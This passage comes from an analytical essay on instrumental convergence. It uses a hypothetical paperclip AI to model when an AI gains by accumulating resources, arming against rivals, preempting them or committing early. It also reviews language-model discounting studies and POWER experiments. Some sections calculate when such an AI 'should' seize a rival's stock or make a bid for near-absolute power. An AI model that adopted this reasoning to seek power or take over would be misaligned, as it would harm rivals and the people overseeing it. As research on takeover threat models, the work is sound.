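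On this account, waiting becomes worthwhile only after a civilization has taken control of all the matter it can reach and has used up every temperature difference within it. It would then have to rely on the temperature difference between its own warm matter and the cooling sky. It would get far more by waiting for the sky's final temperature than by using each small difference as soon as it appeared, which would yield almost nothing after the first round of erasures.

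The reply seems right about the physics of the present universe. Sandberg and colleagues had noted that a civilization could use some other kind of ordered reservoir for erasures, but they assumed that making one would take work unless it occurred naturally. Bennett and colleagues point out that large reservoirs of this kind do occur naturally. Their model is simple, and they say it may miss important features of an expanding universe.

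In terms of the formula, Bennett and colleagues argue in their reply that g is zero for a stock of unused matter, so a civilization with a known goal should start using it immediately. They conclude that it should still gather more, and that the cooling sky is an extra reason to take control of as much of the universe as possible, including matter that would otherwise be worthless.

### Farsighted agents and central positions

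A long horizon can also make flexible positions more valuable. Computer experiments with small mazes show this for POWER, a measure from Turner and colleagues. The agent could move to a neighboring cell or stay put. The experimenters drew a random reward between 0 and 1 for each cell, worked out the best policy, and repeated this for many draws to find the POWER of every cell.

With γ at 0.01, a reward two steps away counts for a hundredth of a reward one step away. POWER then depended almost entirely on the number of adjacent cells. It was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends, and it was about the same at every junction in the maze. With γ at 0.99, a reward ten steps away keeps about 90% of its value. POWER was then concentrated in a few cells near the center, from which the agent could reach every other cell fairly soon. Two junctions with the same immediate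 moves could differ in POWER because the farthest cell was at least ten steps from one and no more than seven from the other. A larger, irregular grid of 220 cells showed the same pattern.

A shortsighted agent that hasn't yet learned its goal can therefore wait at the nearest junction, while a farsighted one may do better to cross half the maze for a more central position. Nothing in these mazes grows, so this effect is separate from the gains from reinvestment. The effect suggests that farsighted agents with different goals might want the same few places, although experiments with a single agent can't show what would happen if they met there.

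### Caring, planning and finishing

People use "horizon" for at least three properties of an AI, only one of which is T. An AI may care about what happens decades from now, be able to plan that far ahead, or be able to carry out a long task without failing, and having one of these properties doesn't guarantee having the others.

The formula for the best time to build depends on how far ahead the AI cares. An AI that cares about the next 40 years but can foresee the results of its actions for only five might ignore everything it can't foresee. It would then behave as if T were five years and commit at once. Or it might recognize that it cares about years it can't yet plan for. That would give it a good reason to accumulate general resources, because it can expect them to be useful later without knowing how it will use them.

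METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. An eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean that the model can run for only eight hours, or that the model's goals concern only the next eight hours.

Newer models can generally manage harder tasks of this kind. *EconEvals* (2025), a set of tests of economic decision-making, gave eight models jobs such as buying supplies, assigning workers and setting prices over 100 rounds. On the hardest versions, scores rose by 18 to 50 percentage points for each year later a model was released, and the paper notes that METR found a similar trend in software tasks. An AI that can finish longer tasks has more time in which it could benefit from reinvestment, if it can reinvest anything during the task. But for an AI that wants only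 to complete a week-long job, accumulating resources would not be worthwhile unless its stock grew several-fold within the week.

It can be hard to tell from behavior whether an AI doesn't care about the future or hasn't thought about it. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They had three language models play games about shared resources, and fitted each model's choices with a discount factor and, separately, a probability that it looked only one step ahead. A player that contributes little may discount the later benefits, may not have considered them, or may not care about the other player. Their method estimates these explanations together and tracks how far one could account for the same choices as another. But the games lasted at most five rounds, so they provide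 little evidence about planning over long periods.

### What language models' choices suggest about their patience

Most studies of time preference in language models use questions that psychologists and economists first put to people. *EconEvals* asked 16 models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum later, with delays from one month to five years, and estimated the yearly interest rate that best matched each model's answers. The rates ran from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with GPT-5 at 4.9% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 11.3%. The answers were fairly consistent for every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro, and giving the user different names made almost no difference.

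These rates come from choices about money, which don't reveal how an agent discounts its final goals. A user who can save and borrow at 5% should take the later sum whenever it pays more than 5%, however impatient they are to spend. A model's rate of 4.9% may therefore only reflect the approximate return on savings. If these were discount rates for final goals, and resources grew at 8% a year with no end date, an agent with GPT-5 mini's rate would never stop accumulating, while one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate would commit at once.

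Other studies also find models more patient than people, but less coherent. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with survey results from 53 countries and found the models clustered at the patient end. Several of them, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek, had a fitted discount factor above 1, which would mean they valued a sum of money more if it came later. If that figure is taken literally, such an agent would put off a purchase until the last possible day even if its money earned nothing. The paper suggests from these figures that the answers may not come from coherent reasoning. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested didn't respond to delays and amounts in the way any normal theory of discounting predicts.

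Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found discount rates three to eight times lower than those of human controls. They also tested whether models take account of a deadline. In 960 prompts, 30 models chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. When the deadline was between one and five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, still chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mainly on the order of the options. The best commercial models chose correctly in 95% to 100% of cases, although some of the smaller ones did so with a crude rule that failed at longer horizons. A model that fails this test doesn't have a usable T, even if its other answers seem patient.

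A model's apparent patience is also fairly easy to change. Rios-Sialer and colleagues adjusted Qwen3-4B's internal activity while it ran, which multiplied the odds that it favored a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. Prompts can have a similar effect. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) found that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt told them to focus on the future. These models also tended to favor the future when answering as AI decision-makers.

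The shape of the discounting may matter as much as the rate. When Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to models' choices, they found that larger models' answers came closer to *hyperbolic* discounting, in which a reward t years away is worth 1/(1 + kt) as much as the same reward now. People's answers tend to follow this curve too. The curve falls steeply at first and then flattens out, so an agent that discounts this way may keep changing its mind.

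Suppose an AI with k = 0.5 can buy clips directly, and its money grows at 20% a year, compounded continuously. Today, spending everything in ten years is worth 1.23 times as much to it as spending now, so it decides to wait. Five years later, waiting the remaining five years is worth only 0.78 times as much as spending immediately, so it spends. Judged from the first day, that outcome is worth 0.78, less than either spending at once or waiting the full ten years. An AI that expected this would have a reason to tie up its money until the tenth year. Mazeika and colleagues take the hyperbolic pattern to mean that larger models place considerable weight on the future. They may be right, but the same pattern would make it harder for a model to keep accumulating resources for a long time.

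It is also unclear how well these answers predict what a model would do with real resources. Abels and colleagues found that preferences estimated from standard questionnaires didn't consistently predict how models behaved in their games, though a model's behavior in one game helped predict its behavior in another. Their questionnaires were about fairness and the environment, but questions about patience could well have the same problem. A better test would be to give a model a growing stock of resources and a fixed end date, and see when it starts to spend.

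## Rivals as a reason to hold power

An AI that knows its goal, has ten years to pursue it and can't grow its stock should build its clip factory on the first day, provided it will keep the factory. If a rival might take the factory, the AI may have to hold some of its stock as power to protect the rest, even though its goal and horizon haven't changed.

Suppose that at the end of each year a rival has a 30% chance of seizing the factory. The AI makes 10 units in the first year, an average of 7 in the second, 4.9 in the third, and so on. Over ten years it expects about 32 units instead of 100. If it could remove the danger by spending a fifth of its stock on guards and computer security, it would make 8 units a year, or 80 in total. An AI that wants only clips should therefore spend that fifth on security, even though security makes no clips.

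The AI should be willing to use up to about two thirds of its stock for complete protection. If protection takes a fifth of the stock, it is worthwhile when the yearly danger is above about 5%. But with only two years left, the factory would make an average of 17 units undefended and 16 defended, so the AI should leave it undefended.

If the AI can convert its defenses into clip machinery at the usual 10% loss, it should do so at the start of the tenth year, because a seizure at the end of that year would not reduce its total. The conversion raises that total to almost 82 units.

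### Fighting over output

The danger is fixed at 30% in this example, but a real rival decides how hard to try. The economists Jack Hirshleifer and Stergios Skaperdas developed the standard model of that decision. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) sets out a version in which each side divides its resources between "guns" and "butter". Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, points out that the same analysis covers lawsuits, strikes, redistributive politics and crime, so the guns can stand for lawyers or hackers.

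Two agents each have resources R. Agent 1 spends G₁ on fighting and agent 2 spends G₂, and they use the rest to produce. Their output goes into a common pool of 2R − G₁ − G₂. Nobody enforces property rights, so agent 1's share of the pool is G₁/(G₁ + G₂). (For an agent that cares only about averages, this could equally be its chance of winning the whole pool.) Its payoff is

V₁ = G₁/(G₁ + G₂) × (2R − G₁ − G₂) = 2R × G₁/(G₁ + G₂) − G₁

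A little more fighting costs agent 1 as much as it spends, and increases the first term at the rate 2R × G₂/(G₁ + G₂)². Agent 1 should keep adding to G₁ until that rate falls to 1. Agent 2 has the same problem, so in equilibrium both spend the same amount, G. The condition then becomes 2R/(4G) = 1, which gives

G = R/2

Each agent spends half of its resources on fighting, so the pool shrinks from 2R to R and each agent gets R/2. If neither had fought, each would have R. But neither gains by disarming alone. An agent that cut its spending on fighting to R/4 would get only a third of a slightly larger pool, about 0.42R, and if one agent were completely unarmed, the other could take everything with a single guard. Two paperclip AIs in this position would each make 50 units over ten years instead of 100.

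More rivals increase the waste. By the same reasoning, each of n equal agents spends G = (n − 1)R/n on fighting, so ten AIs would each spend 90% of their stock and finish with 10 units. Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that conflict tends to be less severe when agents form stable groups, even though the members then have to fight over how to divide the group's winnings.

Having more resources than a rival may not help much. Suppose two agents' stocks would yield 14 and 6 units a year instead of 10 each, and both still spend 5 on fighting. The richer agent produces 9 units a year and the poorer one 1. Since they fight equally hard, they split the total and each gets 5. Hirshleifer (1991) explains in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer contenders have reason to put relatively more into conflict, and that the richer side gains relative to the poorer only when fighting is decisive enough. In this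 example, the richer agent comes out ahead once the poorer one has put its whole stock into fighting and can't match any further increase.

Being more productive can even be a disadvantage. *Cooperation, Conflict And Power In The Absence Of Property Rights* (Skaperdas, 1992) reports that an agent's power falls as the productive value of its resources rises, other things being equal. If two AIs have equal stocks but one is four times as productive, that one gives up four times as much output for each gun. It makes half as many guns as its rival and gets a third of the pool. An AI that is unusually good at making clips therefore has to worry about rivals that are bad at it, provided they can use or sell what they take.

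### How decisive fighting is

The general model has a parameter for the decisiveness of conflict, m, and agent 1's share of the pool is

G₁^m/(G₁^m + G₂^m)

When m is 1, an agent with twice as many guns as its rival gets two thirds of the pool. When m is 1/4, it gets only 54%, so extra guns gain it less. In equilibrium, each agent puts a share m/(m + 1) of its resources into fighting, which is half when m is 1, a third when m is 1/2, and a fifth when m is 1/4. In the last case, two paperclip AIs would make 80 units each, the same as the AI that used a fifth of its stock for complete protection.

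A defender may also have an advantage. Suppose m is 1 and one agent would get 80% of the pool if both had the same number of guns. The favored agent then puts a third of its resources into guns, the other puts in two thirds of its own, and the favored agent gets two thirds of the pool. The advantage shifts some of the burden of arming from the favored agent to its rival, but the total they put into guns is the same as when neither has an advantage.

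In all these cases some fighting is inevitable, because a very small force can take everything from an unarmed rival. This depends on the assumption that only the ratio of the two forces matters. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also describe a version in which the difference between the forces matters instead, so one guard against none gives hardly any advantage. In that version, two equal agents can both stay unarmed in equilibrium if putting its whole stock into guns against an unarmed rival would get either agent no more than about 73% of the pool. Skaperdas similarly concludes that conflict need not result even when agents interact only once, although one may still dominate the other.

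Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of these functions. The model gives a good reason to expect some arming among agents that contest the same output, but R/2 follows from choosing m = 1 and is not a forecast for AI systems.

### Agreements and what it costs to enforce them

Two AIs that each spend half of their stock on fighting would both gain from a ban on weapons. Suppose an outside authority could enforce one in return for a share k of each AI's stock. Each AI would then get (1 − k)R instead of R/(m + 1), so both should accept if k is below m/(m + 1), the share they would otherwise spend on fighting. This limit is half of their stock when m is 1 and a fifth when m is 1/4.

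If nobody can enforce a ban, the agents can still arm themselves and then negotiate over the output. Garfinkel and Skaperdas assume that open conflict destroys part of it, which gives both sides a reason to settle. If it would destroy half, and m is 1, the possible outcomes for two paperclip AIs are these:

| Outcome | Share of stock spent on weapons | Units each AI gets |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced ban, with no enforcement cost | none | 100 |
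| Settlement that splits the gains from peace equally | one third | 67 |
| Settlement in proportion to strength | one half | 50 |
| Open conflict | one half | 25 |

The two settlements differ because the rule for dividing output affects how much an agent gains from an extra gun. If the agents divide everything by strength, they have as much reason to arm as if they were going to fight. Under the other rule, each gets what it would expect from fighting plus half of what they save by not fighting. Here, they therefore divide half of the output by strength and the other half equally, so an agent gains less from an extra gun. Garfinkel and Skaperdas conclude that norms against making threats could reduce arming even without a higher authority.

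*The Costs of Conflict* objects that models of this kind assume fighting is equally destructive however much the agents spend on it, so a fist fight destroys as much as a tank battle. This could matter a good deal for AIs deciding how much power to hold, because if heavily armed agents would destroy almost everything by fighting, they have more to gain from a settlement than lightly armed ones.

A longer horizon can make war more attractive, even though agents in repeated games can usually sustain more cooperation when they care more about the future. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also study a case in which two agents contest a resource that arrives in each of two periods. A war in the first period eliminates the loser, so the winner needs no weapons in the second. If m is 1 and both periods count equally, the agents prefer war whenever it would destroy less than a fifth of the resource. If the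 second period counts half as much, they prefer war only when it would destroy less than a seventh. An AI that cares about the distant future may therefore prefer to fight once so that it can stop arming.

### Keeping the ability to respond

A rival's next move is also hard to predict, which gives an AI a reason to keep some of its power general. Chess players value mobility, the number of moves open to their pieces, for much the same reason. Their goal never changes during the game, but unless they can calculate every line to the end, they need pieces that can respond to moves they didn't foresee.

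Suppose a rival will try once, at the end of the first year, to take everything the paperclip AI owns, by breaking in or hacking its computers. Each method requires its own defense, which uses a fifth of the AI's stock. If the AI builds both defenses, it makes 60 units over ten years. If it builds one and the rival chooses its method at random, the AI makes either 80 units or 8, for an average of 44.

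The AI could also put 78% of its stock into the factory and keep 22% in cash until it sees which attack is coming. After the conversion loss, the cash is just enough for one defense, and the AI makes 78 units. But without enough warning, the rival takes the factory and the cash, and the AI keeps only the 8 or so units it made in the first year. Holding cash beats building both defenses if the AI has at least about a 75% chance of being warned in time.

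A reserve becomes more useful as the number of possible attacks grows. Building five specialized defenses would use up the AI's whole stock and leave nothing for clips, while keeping 22% of it in cash would let the AI counter any one attack.

Waiting for a rival's move is partly like waiting for news about steel prices, but a rival can respond to what the AI has prepared for. A rival that sees guards at the gate can attack the computers instead. An AI that built only one defense would then make 8 units for certain, rather than an average of 44. An uncommitted reserve gives the rival no obvious gap to attack, although a rival that knows how long the AI needs to convert its cash may try to attack before the AI can finish.

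### Power that the agent can't convert

Rivals can give an AI a reason to hold power without giving it a reason to keep that power convertible. In the contest model, agents gain power by turning half of their resources into guns, which they cannot turn back.

Many real defenses are useful for different goals but hard to convert to other uses. A wall would protect a spring factory as well as a clip factory, so building one doesn't tie the AI to clips. But the AI can't melt the wall down into clips or move it to another site. Computers are an exception, because an AI that uses them to watch its network today can use them to plan production tomorrow. Specialized defenses that are already in place work better against a known or sudden threat, while cash and computers work better against a varied threat that gives some warning.

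Rivals also have more reason to steal convertible resources. Any rival can use cash and computers, but one that wants springs could use clip-bending machines only as scrap. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's models, agents spend more on fighting when the prize is larger. If turning its stock into a clip factory cut the yearly danger of seizure from 30% to below 5%, the AI wouldn't need to spend a fifth of its stock on defense, so rivals would give it a reason to commit. Committing wouldn't protect it from another clip maker, or from a rival that wanted the site or wanted the AI out of the way.

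### Experiments with two agents

In *Experiments in instrumental convergence*, Harris and Suo (2022) studied how one agent's position affects what another can achieve. They extended POWER from the single-agent mazes to two agents on a small grid, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. Each agent's reward depended on both agents' positions.

The researchers first worked out the human's best policy for each of many random goals, with the AI moving at random. They then froze that policy and found the AI's best policy against it. They used this order because they assumed a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that their behavior would seem fixed to it. Finally, for every pair of positions, they calculated each agent's expected reward starting from there, averaged over many pairs of goals.

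When the human and AI agents had identical goals on a nine-cell grid, their POWER was identical in every position (a correlation of 1). The human had slightly more POWER when it was in a corner and the AI was in the center (0.921) than when the positions were reversed (0.914). The human gained more from the AI's freedom to move than from its own because the AI was better at pursuing their shared goal.

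When the agents' goals were independent, the correlation between their POWER fell to about −0.5. The human had the most POWER when it was in the center and the AI was in a corner. The AI's POWER hardly depended on where the human was, apparently because the AI could exploit the human's fixed policy almost perfectly. Harris and Suo call this *instrumental misalignment by default*, meaning that positions good for one agent tend to be bad for the other even though their goals are unrelated. The correlation in POWER rose to zero only when the correlation between their goals reached about 0.2, though that figure depends on how the researchers mixed identical and independent goals.

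They repeated the experiment with independent goals in a maze of 31 cells, first letting the agents pass through each other and then forbidding them to occupy the same cell. Harris and Suo found these correlations in POWER:

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Shortsighted agents (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Farsighted agents (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The rule against sharing a cell reduced the conflict between shortsighted agents because both lost POWER when they were next to each other, so both benefited from keeping apart. It increased the conflict between farsighted agents because the AI could now trap the human in a dead-end corridor by standing at the entrance. The AI had the most POWER in positions from which it could soon do this. Evidence of this option appeared fairly abruptly as γ rose above about 0.9.

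Harris and Suo say their conclusions rest on anecdotal examples rather than a systematic investigation, and they report only a handful of the hundreds of experiments they ran. In early tests, the results also depended fairly strongly on how the AI moved while the human was learning. The most important limitation is probably that the human's policy was frozen. The human never learned that a capable AI was present, so it couldn't avoid the corridor or bargain. A human who could adapt might lose much less when the AI had more options.

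Like other results about POWER, these don't show whether an agent with one known goal would hold a strong position or give it up. However, averaging over the *rival's* possible goals is useful even to an agent that is certain of its own goal. If the paperclip AI doesn't know what its rival wants, it has to consider everything the rival might do with the options open to it.

### When near-absolute power is in reach

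Tarsney argues that instrumental convergence predicts behavior best when agents have a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. For an agent that maximizes expected utility, no position could be better than absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and nearly absolute power would be almost as good. Most such agents would be tempted to seek either unless doing so required large sacrifices or they already expected to do very well without it.

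Tarsney contrasts this with a world of many powerful agents, where none can hope for anything like absolute power. Seeking power there usually carries great risks and rules out some attractive options, such as a quiet private life. Knowing that power is useful for most goals may then help relatively little in predicting what a particular agent will do.

Harris and Suo's finding that agents with unrelated goals compete need not conflict with this, because their AI had adapted perfectly to a human who couldn't respond. It was much closer to having absolute power than to being one of many equals. The contest model predicts that equal rivals will arm, but it assumes that they want the same output and that nobody enforces ownership. Tarsney, by contrast, asks what an observer could predict without knowing the agents' goals.

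He also leaves open how far one agent's power comes at the expense of others. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any topping another suggested, they all have absolute power over the pizza at once. Power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other.

Whether a bid for near-absolute power is worthwhile depends heavily on what an agent can expect without one. Suppose the paperclip AI can try to take its only rival's stock at the start, and will make 200 units if it succeeds and none if it fails. If the alternative is the armed standoff, worth 50 units, it should try whenever its chance of success is above 25%. If an enforced agreement already secures it 100 units, it should try only when that chance is above 50%.

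With ten equal agents, taking over everything would be worth 1,000 units and a standoff only 10. A 1% chance of success would then justify an attempt, whereas under an enforced agreement it would take 10%. Many rivals therefore discourage long-shot bids for power only if they make success unlikely enough, or if the agents can count on keeping most of what they have.

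## Rivals as a reason to commit first

Guards and a cash reserve protect what an AI already owns, but they don't stop a rival from taking something the AI doesn't own yet, such as the only site near a cheap steel mill. *Preemption* means acting early so that a rival cannot take the opportunity first.

In the version of the running example with 20% growth, an AI with no rivals does best to accumulate for five years and then build, which gives it 122 units instead of 100. Suppose a rival may at any time buy up every site where a clip factory could run, which would make the AI's uncommitted stock worthless to it. If this danger is 15% a year, the stock's effective growth rate falls to 5%. An AI that waits five years then expects

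10 × 0.9 × e^(0.05 × 5) × 5 ≈ 58 units

so it should build at once. Even a danger of 5% a year would be enough to make building at once the best plan.

The same threat weakens the case for waiting to learn. The AI that would gain 21.5 units by waiting a year for the test of the new bending machine should stop waiting if the chance of a rival taking the site first is above about 18%. For an AI that is 70% sure its goal is clips, and will find out for certain in a year, the limit is about 14%.

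A fixed yearly danger is only a rough stand-in for a rival. Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues point out that it doesn't explain what drives competitors to enter. A real rival also watches the AI and will act sooner if it expects the AI to act sooner.

### How a race uses up its own prize

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, study two firms that can each adopt a new technology. The technology gets cheaper over time, so a firm with no rival would wait. The first firm to adopt has the technology to itself for a while, because the second then has less to gain and waits until the price has fallen further.

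The race works the same way for two paperclip AIs with equal stocks that grow at 20% a year. Suppose whoever builds first gets the better of two sites, and a factory on the other site produces 10% less. An AI sure of the better site would build after five years and make 122 units. An AI left with the worse site would also build after five years and make 110.

If both plan to build after five years, chance decides who gets the better site, and each expects 116 units. But an AI that builds a month earlier is certain to get the better site and makes 122 units. Its rival can work this out and would rather build a month before that. The same reasoning applies to every earlier date at which building first is worth more than 110 units. It stops applying at about two years and four months, when the first builder would make only 110. One AI builds then, and the other waits until the end of the fifth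 year.

Both AIs end up with 110 units. The better site could have given one of them 12 more, but the race to claim it cancelled that gain. Smirnov and Wait (2013), in *Innovation in a generalized timing game*, describe the same effect in Fudenberg and Tirole's result, where the leader enters so early that it loses everything it would have gained by leading.

If the worse site were only half as good, second place would be worth 61 units and first place 100, even on the first day. Both AIs would try to build immediately, and the winner would keep some of its advantage because neither can build before the first day.

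Fudenberg and Tirole find that when the gain from moving first is small enough, both firms can wait and adopt together at the late date that suits them best. This could happen if each could match the other's move within days. They also show that the leader's and follower's payoffs need not be equal when there are more than two firms.

The value of a head start depends on how long it lasts. In one of Smirnov and Wait's examples, customers get used to the first firm's product, and that firm keeps about 70% of the market after one year alone and 89% after three. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues find that even an arbitrarily small head start in a patent race can, under some conditions, let a firm preempt its rivals. This depends on whether a firm that has fallen behind can overtake the leader.

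### The threshold in a race

A race to invest first also lowers how much a project must be worth before an agent commits to it. With volatility at 20% and interest and payout rates of 4%, an agent with no rivals should wait until a project is worth twice its cost. Now suppose that two identical agents want a project that costs 1, and the first to invest gets all of it. If both wait until it is worth 2, each has an even chance of gaining 1, or 0.5 on average. An agent that invests at 1.9 instead gains 0.9 for certain. The other would then rather invest at 1.8, and the undercutting continues until the threshold is just above 1 and the winner gains almost nothing.

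The threshold falls less if second place is worth something. *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages* (Dai, Jiang and Wang, 2023) builds on a standard model in which the second firm to enter a market takes half of it. With the figures above and equal entry costs, the leader enters when the whole market is worth 1⅓ times the cost of entry, and the follower enters at four times. When the leader enters, either position is worth about 0.11 times the cost of entry. An agent with no rivals would value the same opportunity at 0.44 times the cost, because it could wait.

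Firms rarely know their rivals' costs. Lambrecht and Perraudin (1999), in *Real Options and Preemption under Incomplete Information*, find that the investment threshold can then lie anywhere between the break-even point and the level at which a firm with no rivals would invest. Where it lies depends on the range of costs that competitors might have, which affects how much each firm fears being too late.

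Greater uncertainty can even make the first investment happen sooner. Mason and Weeds (2003), in *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?*, find this in some cases where being first is an advantage and each agent's payoff depends on whether the other has invested. One possible explanation is that uncertainty leads the follower to wait longer, which gives the leader more time alone.

### Changing what a rival does

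A commitment can also discourage a rival from competing at all. Munoz-Garcia (2017), in *Strategic Pre-Commitment*, observes that a player can benefit from limiting its own future options if other players change their behavior once they know about it. The economist Thomas Schelling made this argument about bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

Suppose a buyer and a seller would both accept any price between $5,000 and $10,000 for a used car. If the buyer can bind himself never to pay more than $5,000, and the seller can verify this, the seller does best to accept $5,000. The buyer gets a better deal by giving up options. POWER doesn't capture this kind of gain when it is calculated with the other side's behavior held fixed, as in Harris and Suo's experiments with a frozen human policy.

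Building a factory can have the same effect. Suppose a steel mill supplies enough wire for 10 units of clips a year, and a rival will build a spring factory if it expects to get half of that wire. If the paperclip AI holds cash for a year, the rival builds its factory, and the AI has wire for only 5 units a year, or 45 over the remaining nine years. If on the first day the AI builds a factory large enough to use all the wire, the rival goes elsewhere and the AI makes 100 units over the ten years.

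This works only because the AI's machines are useless for anything else. Once it has installed them, the AI has a strong reason to keep buying wire, even at a high price. If it could sell the machines for what they cost, the rival might reasonably expect it to stop buying when wire became expensive. A large conversion loss, which is a reason not to commit when an agent is alone, makes the commitment believable to a rival.

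Ruble (2016), in *The scaling up of capacity in duopoly under uncertainty*, traces the main ideas about commitment through capacity to a 1980 article by Avinash Dixit. One of Dixit's results is that extra capacity won't keep rivals out unless the firm can commit to using it, because capacity is no threat to rivals who know it will stay idle.

A commitment of this kind works only if the rival learns of it, believes it, and can still change course. If a seller has already bound herself to accept no less than $8,000 for a car, a buyer who then binds himself to pay no more than $5,000 loses the car. The rival must also be likely to back down when challenged. Smit and Trigeorgis, in *Quantifying the Strategic Option Value of Technology Investments*, distinguish markets in which one firm's aggressive behavior makes its competitors less aggressive from those in which it makes them more aggressive.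 In the second kind, an early commitment may start a price war that leaves all the firms worse off.

Smit and Trigeorgis also mention the compact disc. Philips could discourage Sony and others from building their own plants by building a large one itself. But if the public seemed unlikely enough to accept the discs, Philips would have had a good reason to wait, because the plant would lose money if the market failed, even if it had kept rivals out.

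### When both sides commit

If the first side to commit wins, both sides have a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that AI systems could get into such a race and bind themselves before thinking carefully. His standard case is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, but if both drivers do it at the same moment, they crash.

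Kokotajlo's argument is about agents that choose only by the consequences of their actions and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat, even an unfair one, unless it cares enough about its reputation. It also makes threats when it expects them to work. The outcome between these agents depends on who learns of whose commitment before choosing, which may differ from the order in which they committed.

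Commitments can lead to conflict even when neither side is greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but define fairness differently. Suppose they must divide 100 units, and the second AI cannot use more than 50. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two gains, gives each of them 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which divides the gains in proportion to the most that each could get, gives the first AI 67 and the second 33. If the first AI insists on 67 and the second on 50, their demands add up to 117, and each is committed to punishing the other for demanding too much.

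Kokotajlo argues that even capable AIs might fail to foresee this, because each side gains by committing before it has learned much, even though both would do better if both learned more first. He also thinks AIs could make binding commitments more easily than people, because they might be able to alter their own code. But he says he holds these claims weakly, and he isn't certain that the problem is a large one.

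*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that an agent need not rush to commit before its rival, because it could avoid looking at the rival's commitment until it had carefully chosen its own. The paper also proposes that both sides make penalties proportional to the conflict. In its example, each side demands 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half a point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51%. Each finishes with 47%, so a small disagreement does only a little damage.

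That rule gives much less protection against large disagreements. If each side demanded 60%, each would finish with 20%, and if each demanded two thirds, nothing would be left. A note added later to the 2025 article describes a potentially fatal flaw. An agent might do better by giving in to opponents that had bound themselves without knowing it would give in, so binding oneself early and blindly could be a winning strategy after all. The author still thought that proportional penalties might keep small overlaps from turning into disasters, which seems the more useful part of the proposal.

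### When it is better to wait or go second

Sometimes the first mover uses a lot of resources to find out what works. Suppose two paperclip AIs can each build a factory with the untested bending machine today, or wait a year to see how the other's machine performs. An AI that builds today expects 100 units. One that waits expects 121.5 if its rival builds, but only 81 if its rival also waits, because it has lost a year and learned nothing.

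Each rival would prefer the other to go first. This is a *war of attrition*, in which each side holds out in the hope that the other will give in. If each can wait only once and neither knows what the other will do, they are in equilibrium when each builds with a probability of about 47%, which leaves a 28% chance that both wait. *The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare* (Thijssen, Huisman and Kort, 2003) studies firms that can gain market share by investing first or information by investing second. It finds that the outcome is either a race or a war of attrition.

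A war of attrition, in which each firm waits for the other to enter first, can last a long time. *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage* (Dai, Jiang and Wang, 2022) models a market where the second firm to enter pays no more than half of what the first pays, and follows it in immediately. Suppose the leader pays 10 and the follower 4, each then earns 1 a year, and the interest rate is 5%. A firm that delays gives up 0.5 a year after interest, but saves 6 if the other firm goes first. In equilibrium, each firm enters at a rate of 0.5/6, or about 8% a year. The market therefore stays empty for six years on average, although either firm could have entered at a profit from the first day.

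In the 2023 model by Dai and colleagues, moving first and moving second both have advantages, and the outcome depends heavily on the ratio of the leader's entry cost to the follower's. If the leader pays no more than the follower, firms race to enter once demand is high enough. If the leader pays far more, firms always prefer to go second. If the leader pays somewhat more, firms may race when demand is moderate but wait when it is high, because a follower would then enter so soon that the leader would have little or no time alone in the market.

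Volatility can also outweigh the benefit of going first. Ruble reports that Spencer and Brander (1992), in *Pre-commitment and flexibility*, found that a leading firm should give up early commitment when demand is volatile enough. In a similar example from Ruble, a unit of capacity costs 0.5 today and will later cost either 0.5 + a or 0.5 − a, with equal probability. Committing early is worth 1/32 and staying flexible is worth (1 + 4a²)/36, so staying flexible is worth more if the cost could move by more than about 35% in either direction.

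A firm that can divide its investment can commit part of it early and decide on the rest later. If a is 0.4, it should buy 0.05 units of capacity early, instead of the 0.25 it would buy if it had to commit everything at once. In some markets, high volatility may even prevent the race to invest first. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* finds that, when demand is volatile enough, two firms invest together at the date that is best for society.

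### What the rival can take

Whether rivals give the paperclip AI more reason to hold power or to commit depends mainly on what they might take. In the version with 20% growth, a danger of 15% a year has these effects:

| What the rival may take | Units if the AI builds at once | Units if it waits five years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 122 |
| The uncommitted stock, or its use | 100 | 58 |
| The factory | 52 | 86 |
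| Either one | 52 | 41 |

If only the factory is at risk, the AI should build it late to give the rival less time to take it. If everything is equally at risk, the AI should build at once, because its cash is no safer than the factory.

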